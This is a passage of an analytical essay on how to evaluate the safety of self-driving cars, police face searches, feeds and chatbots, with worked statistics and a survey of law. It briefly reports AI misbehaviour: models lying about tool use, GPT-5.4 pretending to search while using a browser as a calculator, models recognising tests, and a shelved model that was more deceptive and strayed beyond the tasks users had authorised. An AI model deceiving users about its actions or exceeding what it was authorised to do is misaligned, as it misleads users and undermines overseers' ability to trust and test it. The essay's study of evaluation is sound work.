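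The researchers found that participants often didn't know which facts the model needed. Models also mixed good and bad suggestions in one reply, and participants struggled to tell them apart. Some ignored a correct diagnosis. If s is the chance that the user supplies the necessary facts, k the chance that the model then answers correctly, and u the chance that the user recognises and follows the answer, then roughly

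chance of a good outcome = s × k × u

With invented values of 60% for both s and u and 95% for k, the result is 34%. An exam score measures k, but even a perfect model, with k at 100%, would raise the result only to 36%.

Small differences in wording also mattered. Two participants described the same case of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o, including headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the "worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, and got the correct advice to seek help at once. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and got advice to rest in a dark room for a possible migraine. Following that advice could kill somebody with this kind of bleeding. A test with one fixed wording per scenario would have recorded only one of these results.

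The exact percentages probably don't apply to patients today. The models date from late 2024, and current ones may be better at asking for missing facts. The participants were also acting out a scenario, whereas people who are really ill can describe symptoms that no script mentions, but may also be frightened or confused. Still, standard tests without human users had not predicted how badly people would do. The control group also shows that a model can have far more medical knowledge than its users without helping them more than a search engine would.

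### Instructions spread over several messages

Mahdi says people tend to give a chatbot information gradually rather than all at once. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how this affects a model's answers by splitting test questions into pieces. In one question, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, then adds one fact per message.

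By the end, the model has the same information as in the original question, but across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average. Models often guessed the missing details, offered a full solution too early and then kept relying on it after the user had supplied the facts. When Laban and Hayashi ran the same conversations repeatedly, the best runs were only slightly worse than with the complete question. The gap between the best and worst runs grew a lot, however, so two people with the same problem can get very different help.

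Newer models still have this problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss shrank from 39% to 33% when Laban's team tested the next generation of models. On Python programming tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found smaller losses with chatbots that search a collection of documents before answering. They ran 1.5 million simulated conversations about 750 factual questions and scored answers on a 100-point scale by how closely they matched the correct ones. Average quality fell by 11.7% when the system searched with all the user's messages and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest. With all the messages, the gap between good and bad runs grew from 13.4 points to 19.7, while the best runs lost 1.9 points.

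Some models kept nearly all of their accuracy in conversation. Google's Gemma 4 lost only 0.7 points, while OpenAI's 5.6 Luna, which scored highest in both conditions, lost 5.4. Llama 3.3 was 5.1 points ahead of Gemma on complete questions but about level with it in conversation. This is a problem for Hardt's defence of benchmarks, which depends on models keeping much the same ranking when the data change.

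*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) reports a similar change in ranking on questions from real patients. Claude Haiku scored 72.3 out of 100 on patients' first questions and GPT-4o scored 58.2, but by the second follow-up Haiku had dropped to 47.3, below GPT-4o's 50.2. GPT-5 fell from 75.2 to 59.0. The follow-ups were different questions and may have been harder, so these drops measure the effect of conversation less cleanly than the split instructions do.

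Developers can recover some of the loss without a better model. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the loss to a breakdown between user and model, not to a lack of ability. Adding a step that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions significantly reduced it. Handa and Azad found that repeating the user's earlier messages could remove the loss completely for some search methods but only partly for others. A held-out score for the model alone can't show whether the finished product includes such a step or how well it works.

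These experiments all use tasks with correct answers and cooperative simulated users who eventually supply every fact, so Laban and Hayashi think real losses are probably larger. The experiments also provide little evidence about a distressed person who talks to a bot for weeks. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues worry that a bot can accept one unsupported idea after another until the whole conversation rests on them. They scored 27 simulated conversations of 12 turns each, too few to estimate how often this happens.

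### Failures too rare for the test

Suppose that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in a share ε of conversations, and that testers try m random prompts. As Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, notes, the chance that the test misses the problem completely is

(1 − ε)^m

If a bot fails in one of every 10,000 conversations, the chance that a test of 1,000 prompts shows no failures is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. Over 100 million conversations, the same failure would happen about 10,000 times. Science News reports that people ask ChatGPT more than 40 million health questions a day. If one in 10,000 answers were dangerous, that would be about 4,000 dangerous answers a day.

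Testers need about 30,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in about 1 in 10,000 replies, by the same arithmetic as for miles without a death. A person or a program must also recognise the failure among the replies. For a failure in 1% of conversations, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the number at 299.

Kaur also calculates how little evidence a test without failures can provide. Suppose a developer hopes to have cut a failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, and the new version passes all 520 prompts in a test. A version with the old rate would do this 59% of the time, and one with the lower rate 77% of the time. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now put the chance of the lower rate at about 56%.

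Testers can find more failures by testing the kinds of conversations where failures are likely. Suppose that 0.15% of conversations involve somebody who is thinking about suicide, and the bot handles one in 15 of those badly. That is only one in 10,000 of all conversations, but it affects the people whom a bad answer can hurt most. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain only one or two from this group, while a test made up of 1,000 such conversations would produce about 67 failures.

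Kaur makes a similar argument for red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to provoke failures. Suppose an attack works 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one. A single failed attack is then as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 random prompts without a failure, when those prompts are used to distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. These attack success rates are illustrative, and testers seldom know the real ones. An attack that works equally often on both kinds of model provides no evidence of safety.

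OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure, and the estimates don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed.

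Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

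These are allegations, and even if courts accept them, they won't show how often bots fail. Lawyers look for the conversations that ended worst, and outsiders don't know how many similar ones ended well. A bot might also talk some people out of suicide, and those people have no reason to sue. To learn whether a bot does more good than harm, researchers would need a comparison group, as in the Oxford trial.

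### Replaying real conversations

Developers can avoid many of the problems with artificial prompts by testing a new model on what people really wrote. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company does this. It takes recent conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models, removes identifying details and deletes the old model's last reply. The new model writes a replacement, and another model checks it for about 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about using a tool. After release, OpenAI measures how often the same behaviours occur in real use and compares those rates with the test results.

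The study used about 1.3 million conversations across the GPT-5 series. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 it might have been 15 or 6.7. Such a forecast is much more useful for a safety decision than a score on a fixed set of questions, because it estimates how often something will go wrong and OpenAI can later check it. Recent models often flag conversations as likely tests, which makes their test results a weaker guide to ordinary use. But GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones and far below the nearly 100% for traditional tests.

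Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that, among behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of 13 right. But for GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It was more accurate for only 11 of 20 behaviours, and its average accuracy was no higher.

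In one forecast, OpenAI greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. It expected this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mostly to differences between the replay software and the real product, which engineers can probably reduce. Replay would also have revealed this behaviour in GPT-5.1 before release if OpenAI had used it then.

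Replay resembles open-loop testing of a self-driving car. The new model writes only one reply in each conversation, and the earlier turns come from a conversation with the old model. The test therefore can't show what happens after the new model has agreed with someone for an hour. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating more turns in early experiments, but their graders judged only the last reply. Judging one reply may be enough to catch lies about tools, but it may not be enough to detect a delusion that grows over weeks.

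OpenAI also says that the method can't measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. With 40 million health questions a day, a fault at that rate would produce 200 bad answers daily. Replay would have given the testers of the 2025 GPT-4o update realistic conversations, but they would still have needed a grader that treated flattery as a fault.

Independent auditors could run a less accurate version of this test without access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data.

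### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

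This is good evidence that tests can stop a model's release, and that OpenAI now treats bad behaviour as a reason to stop one. In April 2025, it overruled its testers because the numbers looked good. With Astra, it had tests for the behaviour in question and gave up a planned release because of the results.

The decision to withhold the model is weaker evidence that the tests predict real conversations, because the public never used it. The decision may have prevented serious harm, or the tests may have exaggerated the problem. It also doesn't show how many faults the same tests miss in models that pass. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If it publishes its forecasts for that model alongside the rates it finds in use, as it did for GPT-5.4, outsiders will be able to judge the tests by how far the forecasts were off.

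## What safety assurance would require for each system

OpenAI's replay test produces a forecast that the company can later compare with what happened. The other three systems need a similar claim, specific enough to turn out false. Lin and colleagues call the terms of such a claim an evaluation contract. Before treating crash reports or logs as evidence, the evaluator writes down which ability the claim is about, which outcome counts, how often that outcome could have happened, under what conditions, who recorded it and what the comparison is.

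For safety assurance, the claim "Fewer than one in 10,000 of this force's searches leads to the arrest of an innocent person" is more useful than "Our face search is 99.9% accurate" because it specifies the harm, its maximum rate and the police force using the system.

The table lists a possible claim for each system and what would be needed to support it. The entries are proposals based on the failures described earlier, and none of the laws discussed below requires everything listed for any of the four systems.

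| System | Claim | Held-out evidence that helps | Further evidence | Signal to stop or restrict use | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | On approved roads and in approved weather, it injures fewer people per mile than careful human drivers | Detection scores by weather, light and type of pedestrian | Closed-loop tests of each known hazard, including remote staff; crash record with published miles | A failure recurs after the company reported a fix; close calls per mile rise after an update | Vehicle regulator and crash investigators |
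| Police face search | Police arrest nobody on a match alone, and very few innocent people at all | Hit and false alarm rates by group, on pictures like those police have | Trials of reviewers; the outcome of every search | An arrest without independent evidence; a retest above the false alarm limit | A regulator independent of the police |
| Feed | The ranking does not seriously harm any large group of users, including teenagers | Predictions tested on randomly shown items | Long randomised trials that measure health and regret, with separate results for heavy users | Serious harm in one group, whatever the average | An auditor whom the platform does not choose; outside researchers |
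| Chatbot | Dangerous replies about health or suicide stay below a stated rate, and users do no worse than with a search engine | Replayed conversations; tests made up of high-risk conversations | Trials with real users; grades for whole conversations; rates after release | A rate in use far above the forecast | Outside evaluators with access to logs |

The safety claim for feeds is the hardest to write because a platform and its critics may disagree about which changes in a teenager's life count as harm, whereas everyone agrees that a car should not injure people. The two sides would have to agree on which outcome to measure before the trial, or the platform could pick whichever one came out well.

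For chatbots, Kasneci and Kasneci want developers to assess whole interactions and to decide in advance when a bot should defer, call in a human reviewer or lose the ability to act. They would also separate the model that proposes an action from the software that authorises it. A bot could then look up a bank balance on its own, but a large transfer would need verification through an independent channel. This would limit the damage from failures that testing missed.

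### A police face search, worked through

The claim that police arrest nobody on a face recognition match alone needs a definition of "alone". An eyewitness may be reacting to the same resemblance that produced the match, so the case file should contain at least one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's appearance, such as a fingerprint or a phone record.

A force could follow this rule and still arrest innocent people on thin evidence, for example because the suspect lives nearby. So the force also needs a limit on wrongful arrests. For searches in which the culprit isn't in the gallery,

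wrongful arrests per search = (1 − g) × a × b × c

Here g is the share of searches in which the culprit is in the gallery, and a is the share of the remaining searches in which the software names somebody, who is therefore innocent. Reviewers accept a share b of these innocent candidates, and detectives fail to clear a share c of the accepted ones before an arrest. The formula leaves out searches in which the culprit is in the gallery but the reviewer picks somebody else.

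The next table shows wrongful arrests per 1,000 searches. It sets g to 60%, the invented figure used earlier, and b to 28%, the error rate from research on human reviewers.

| Search | Police arrest every accepted candidate (c = 1) | Independent evidence clears 19 in 20 (c = 0.05, invented) |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 112 | 5.6 |
| Threshold of 0.80, at the laboratory's false alarm rate | 3.0 | 0.15 |
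| Threshold of 0.80, if false matches spread evenly over the national database | 105 | 5.3 |

Independent evidence reduces wrongful arrests by a factor of 20 in every row. The threshold reduces them either by a factor of 37 or by almost nothing, and the force can't tell which from the published test. The reviewers' error rate may also be higher than 28% when the one candidate they see is a strong lookalike.

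The force could cheaply measure the false alarm rate on its real gallery by using ordinary shop cameras to photograph volunteers who have never been in custody, then searching for them in the full database. Every candidate above the threshold would be a false alarm. If 300 volunteers produced none, the force could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1% for people and pictures like these. Testing six demographic groups separately would take 1,800 volunteers. The force could also repeat the searches with smaller, darker and more sharply angled pictures to find the image quality below which it should refuse to search.

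To test its reviewers, the force could slip the volunteers' candidate lists into their ordinary work. With a hundred lists, it could measure an error rate of 28% to within about 9 percentage points. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that people who act on an AI recommendation should justify the decision in their own words. Reviewers could do this before seeing the similarity score, which would make it harder to simply approve the software's choice.

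| Safeguard | Rule | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality | No search below the tested limit | Laboratory results for small and turned faces |
| Threshold | Set for each group's false alarm rate, not just the average | UK laboratory results by group |
| Gallery size | Retest on the full gallery, and again when it grows | A UK test on about 180,000 images, for a database of over 19 million |
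| Reviewers | Hidden tests during normal work | Research trials, but no known public results for a force's own reviewers |
| Independent evidence | Recorded before an arrest or warrant request | Written policies in some forces |
| Outcomes | Recorded for every search, including those with no match | Counts of searches and some arrests |
| Suspension | Set before use begins | No known public rule based on measured errors |

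Detroit comes closest to meeting the requirement for independent evidence. In 2024 its police settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom they had wrongly arrested after a face search. They agreed not to arrest anyone based solely on a face match or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. But the Kentucky case described earlier shows that a written policy isn't enough. An officer who requests a warrant after a face search should have to tell the judge that the search produced the suspect's name, what threshold it used and what other evidence points to the suspect.

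The suspension rule needs two parts. First, a single arrest without independent evidence breaks the first claim, so the force should stop that unit's searches until it knows what happened. The second part covers the limit on wrongful arrests, which is statistical. If the limit is one per 10,000 searches, a force whose true rate is exactly at the limit would make three or more wrongful arrests in 5,000 searches only about 1.4% of the time. Three would therefore be a reasonable threshold for suspending the whole system, although the force should investigate the first one immediately.

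An outside reviewer could look for wrongful arrests that never became public by examining a random sample of arrests that followed a face recognition match, including those that ended in guilty pleas. No police force is known to publish this kind of information, and the second claim can't be checked without it.

### What European law requires of face searches

The EU's AI Act already makes a version of the first claim a legal requirement. Under Article 26, police may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a face search of recorded images. Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can exempt the police if lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate.

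The Act classes such searches as high-risk, and only some of the further duties this brings concern predictive accuracy. Under Article 9, the provider has to identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and test the system against limits set in advance. Article 15 covers accuracy and robustness, and the provider has to state the system's accuracy in the instructions. Article 72 requires the provider to collect performance data for as long as the system is in use.

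The logging duty in Article 12 requires the software to be able to record when each search took place, which gallery it used and who verified the result, but it requires the searched picture only for searches that led to a match. In the worked example, an auditor with only this minimum log could count the searches without a match but couldn't find out whether bad pictures caused the misses.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. Systems already in use by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A police force that installs a face search system next year could therefore use it for more than two years before most of the duties apply. In the meantime, existing EU data protection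 law restricts police decisions based solely on automated processing.

Lawmakers also softened the monitoring duty. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the European Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. Instead, it has to publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin. Without a binding template, one provider might monitor wrongful identifications while another monitors mainly server uptime.

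### Feeds and chatbots

The main European duties for ordinary feeds come from the Digital Services Act; the AI Act does not list these feeds as high-risk. The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess their risks to minors, mental well-being, elections and fundamental rights at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must cover the recommender system. Each platform must also reduce the risks, offer a feed that isn't based on profiling and pay for an independent audit every year.

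This goes well beyond click prediction, but the Act sets no measure of harm and no limit that would force a platform to withdraw a ranking formula. A platform can describe a risk to teenagers, list the steps it has taken and pass an audit by an auditor it chose, all without running a long trial on teenagers' health.

The Act's data access provisions may prove more useful. Approved researchers can request internal data to study these risks, and platforms have to give qualified researchers access to public data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data. US federal law places no general duty on platforms to assess their feeds for such risks. Meta's limits for teenagers come from a settlement that binds only Meta.

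A general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk either. Its provider has to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, and the makers of the most capable models have to evaluate those models, reduce serious large-scale risks and report serious incidents. These duties cover more than accuracy, but the risks makers have to assess are mostly larger than one person getting bad medical advice. They don't require a trial like the Oxford one, with ordinary people using the finished product. A California law passed in 2025 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but not to show in a trial that the protocol works.

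### Self-driving cars under UN, British and American rules

The law requires more of the kinds of evidence discussed here for self-driving cars than for the other three systems. The AI Act leaves vehicles mostly to separate approval rules, which the EU has had for fully automated vehicles since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will need audited safety management, credible simulators and track tests, continuous monitoring after release and a device that records safety data. They must also show that the car poses no unreasonable risk. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety case and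 on monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark. A manufacturer therefore can't pass by tuning its software to a published list of test drives, but approval depends heavily on how competent and sceptical the authority's assessors are.

The rules are not yet in force. The June vote covered two texts, a global technical regulation that countries write into their own law and a UN Regulation under which they recognise one another's approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to the UN Regulation. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it should take effect at the end of January 2027.

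Great Britain is building its own system for regulating self-driving vehicles under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes three layers: technical approval of the vehicle, authorisation for it to drive itself, and regulation once it is in use, with powers to monitor data and a separate body to investigate incidents. The transport secretary must also assess the whole fleet's performance every year. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

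The British safety standard for self-driving cars is a "careful and competent" human driver. The government considers this a higher bar than the average driver because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. It cites Waymo's results as evidence that self-driving cars can be safer than the average driver, but notes that the results come from one company and from outside the UK. Nobody has measured how often careful and competent drivers crash. If their injury rate were half the average, Waymo's 82% reduction relative to the average driver would be a 64% reduction relative to a careful and competent one. A company whose cars were only 40% safer than average would not meet the standard.

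The government's draft avoids this problem by judging behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. It assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. The school bus cases give reason to doubt this, because Waymo's cars normally stopped for buses and would probably have passed a short test of this behaviour. The annual review could show whether the assumption holds if the government collects data on miles driven as well as crashes.

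The United States mostly acts after something has gone wrong. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA relies on crash reports, defect investigations and recalls. It amended its crash-reporting order in 2025. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version no longer requires some reports and does little about companies that report too few crashes. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* requested approval to collect the reports for three more years.

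Bills in Congress, including the SELF DRIVE Act, which covers self-driving cars generally, would add safety cases. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objects that the draft would not make companies routinely submit their safety cases to the regulator, Smart Cities Dive reports. If he is right, the regulator might not see a safety case until after a crash. Safety cases also pose a legal difficulty because judging one takes discretion, while US vehicle standards must be "stated in objective terms", as Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* points out.

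A second bill, on surface transport, has a safety case rule for heavy trucks and other commercial vehicles. The rule would exclude most robotaxis, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*. Holland & Knight (2026) reported in June that the House committee responsible for vehicle safety had put no major self-driving provisions in its part of the legislation.

### Published evidence that outsiders can't fully check

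The National Physical Laboratory's 2025 report on UK police face recognition software is one of the best published audits of any of the four systems. It gives error rates by threshold and demographic group, including results that were embarrassing for the government, which funded the work. Readers can check the report's arithmetic, but they can't learn from it how many innocent people the police investigated, because it didn't cover real police searches.

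Waymo publishes its miles, crashes and methods for real driving, but outsiders have to trust its mileage figures. Lin and colleagues accept that evaluators often need the operator's data to do the work properly, and recommend open methods and independent replication where possible. A regulator could also check the mileage against the cars' own records for a random sample of days.

Companies have reasons to keep some of this material confidential, since a full safety case may reveal trade secrets and chatbot logs contain some of the most private things people write. That justifies not publishing the raw material, but it is a weak reason to withhold it from a regulator. The amended AI Act lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation through the market regulator, in a form that both people and computers can read. For chatbots, auditors could send the company a grading program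 to run on the private logs and receive only the counts. They would also need to plant some known bad conversations in the logs to check that the company had run the program on all of them.

Privacy law can also make bias harder to find, because a company can't compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing people's ethnicity. Makers of high-risk systems have a narrow permission to use such sensitive data to find and correct bias, and the 2026 amendments extend it to the organisations that use those systems. This could help a police force run the volunteer test by group.

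Cost is a stronger objection to some of these requirements than to others. The operator of a national police database can easily afford a test with 1,800 volunteers. Meta can afford a trial with tens of thousands of teenagers, but a new app with a few thousand users can't. The Digital Services Act addresses this by placing its heaviest duties on the largest platforms, which makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users. That approach makes less sense for face searches, because a small police department can jail an innocent person as easily as a large one.

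### Approval after an update

All four kinds of system can change after approval. Fully reviewing every change would delay updates, including safety fixes, but if nobody reviews changes, the software in use will soon differ from the software that was approved.

Crash counts alone reveal a bad update too slowly to fill the gap left by held-out testing. An update that tripled Waymo's injury crash rate, from 0.67 to about 2 per million miles, would raise the expected number of such crashes over 5 million miles from about 3 to 10. Over that distance, a rule to stop an update at seven crashes would catch the bad one about 87% of the time, and would stop one that left the crash rate unchanged about 5% of the time. But if only 5% of the fleet runs the update, covering 5 million miles takes about 25 weeks, even if the whole fleet drives 4 million miles a week. Running the update on the whole fleet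 would shorten the test to nine days but expose many more people to it.

Companies therefore need signals that appear sooner than injuries, such as hard braking, near misses or entries into closed lanes. These are proxies too, and companies have to keep checking that the signals rise before injuries do. Dong and colleagues suggest continuously re-estimating the main quantities in a safety argument while the system is in use. If the argument assumes one dangerous encounter per 1,000 hours and the cars start meeting one every 100 hours, the approval no longer holds, even if the software is unchanged.

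The amount of review could depend on the change. For a routine update, the company would rerun every past failure in a closed loop, release the update in stages and file the results. A change to the operating conditions, the sensors or the way one part uses another's output would need fresh approval. Similarly, the AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, but not for changes that the provider planned and had assessed at the start.

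Companies would have an incentive to describe every change as routine. The Waymo release behind the school bus recall might have looked routine, because it only changed a prediction method. The regulator could discourage misclassification by auditing a random sample of updates and requiring new approval for every change from a company that had misclassified one.
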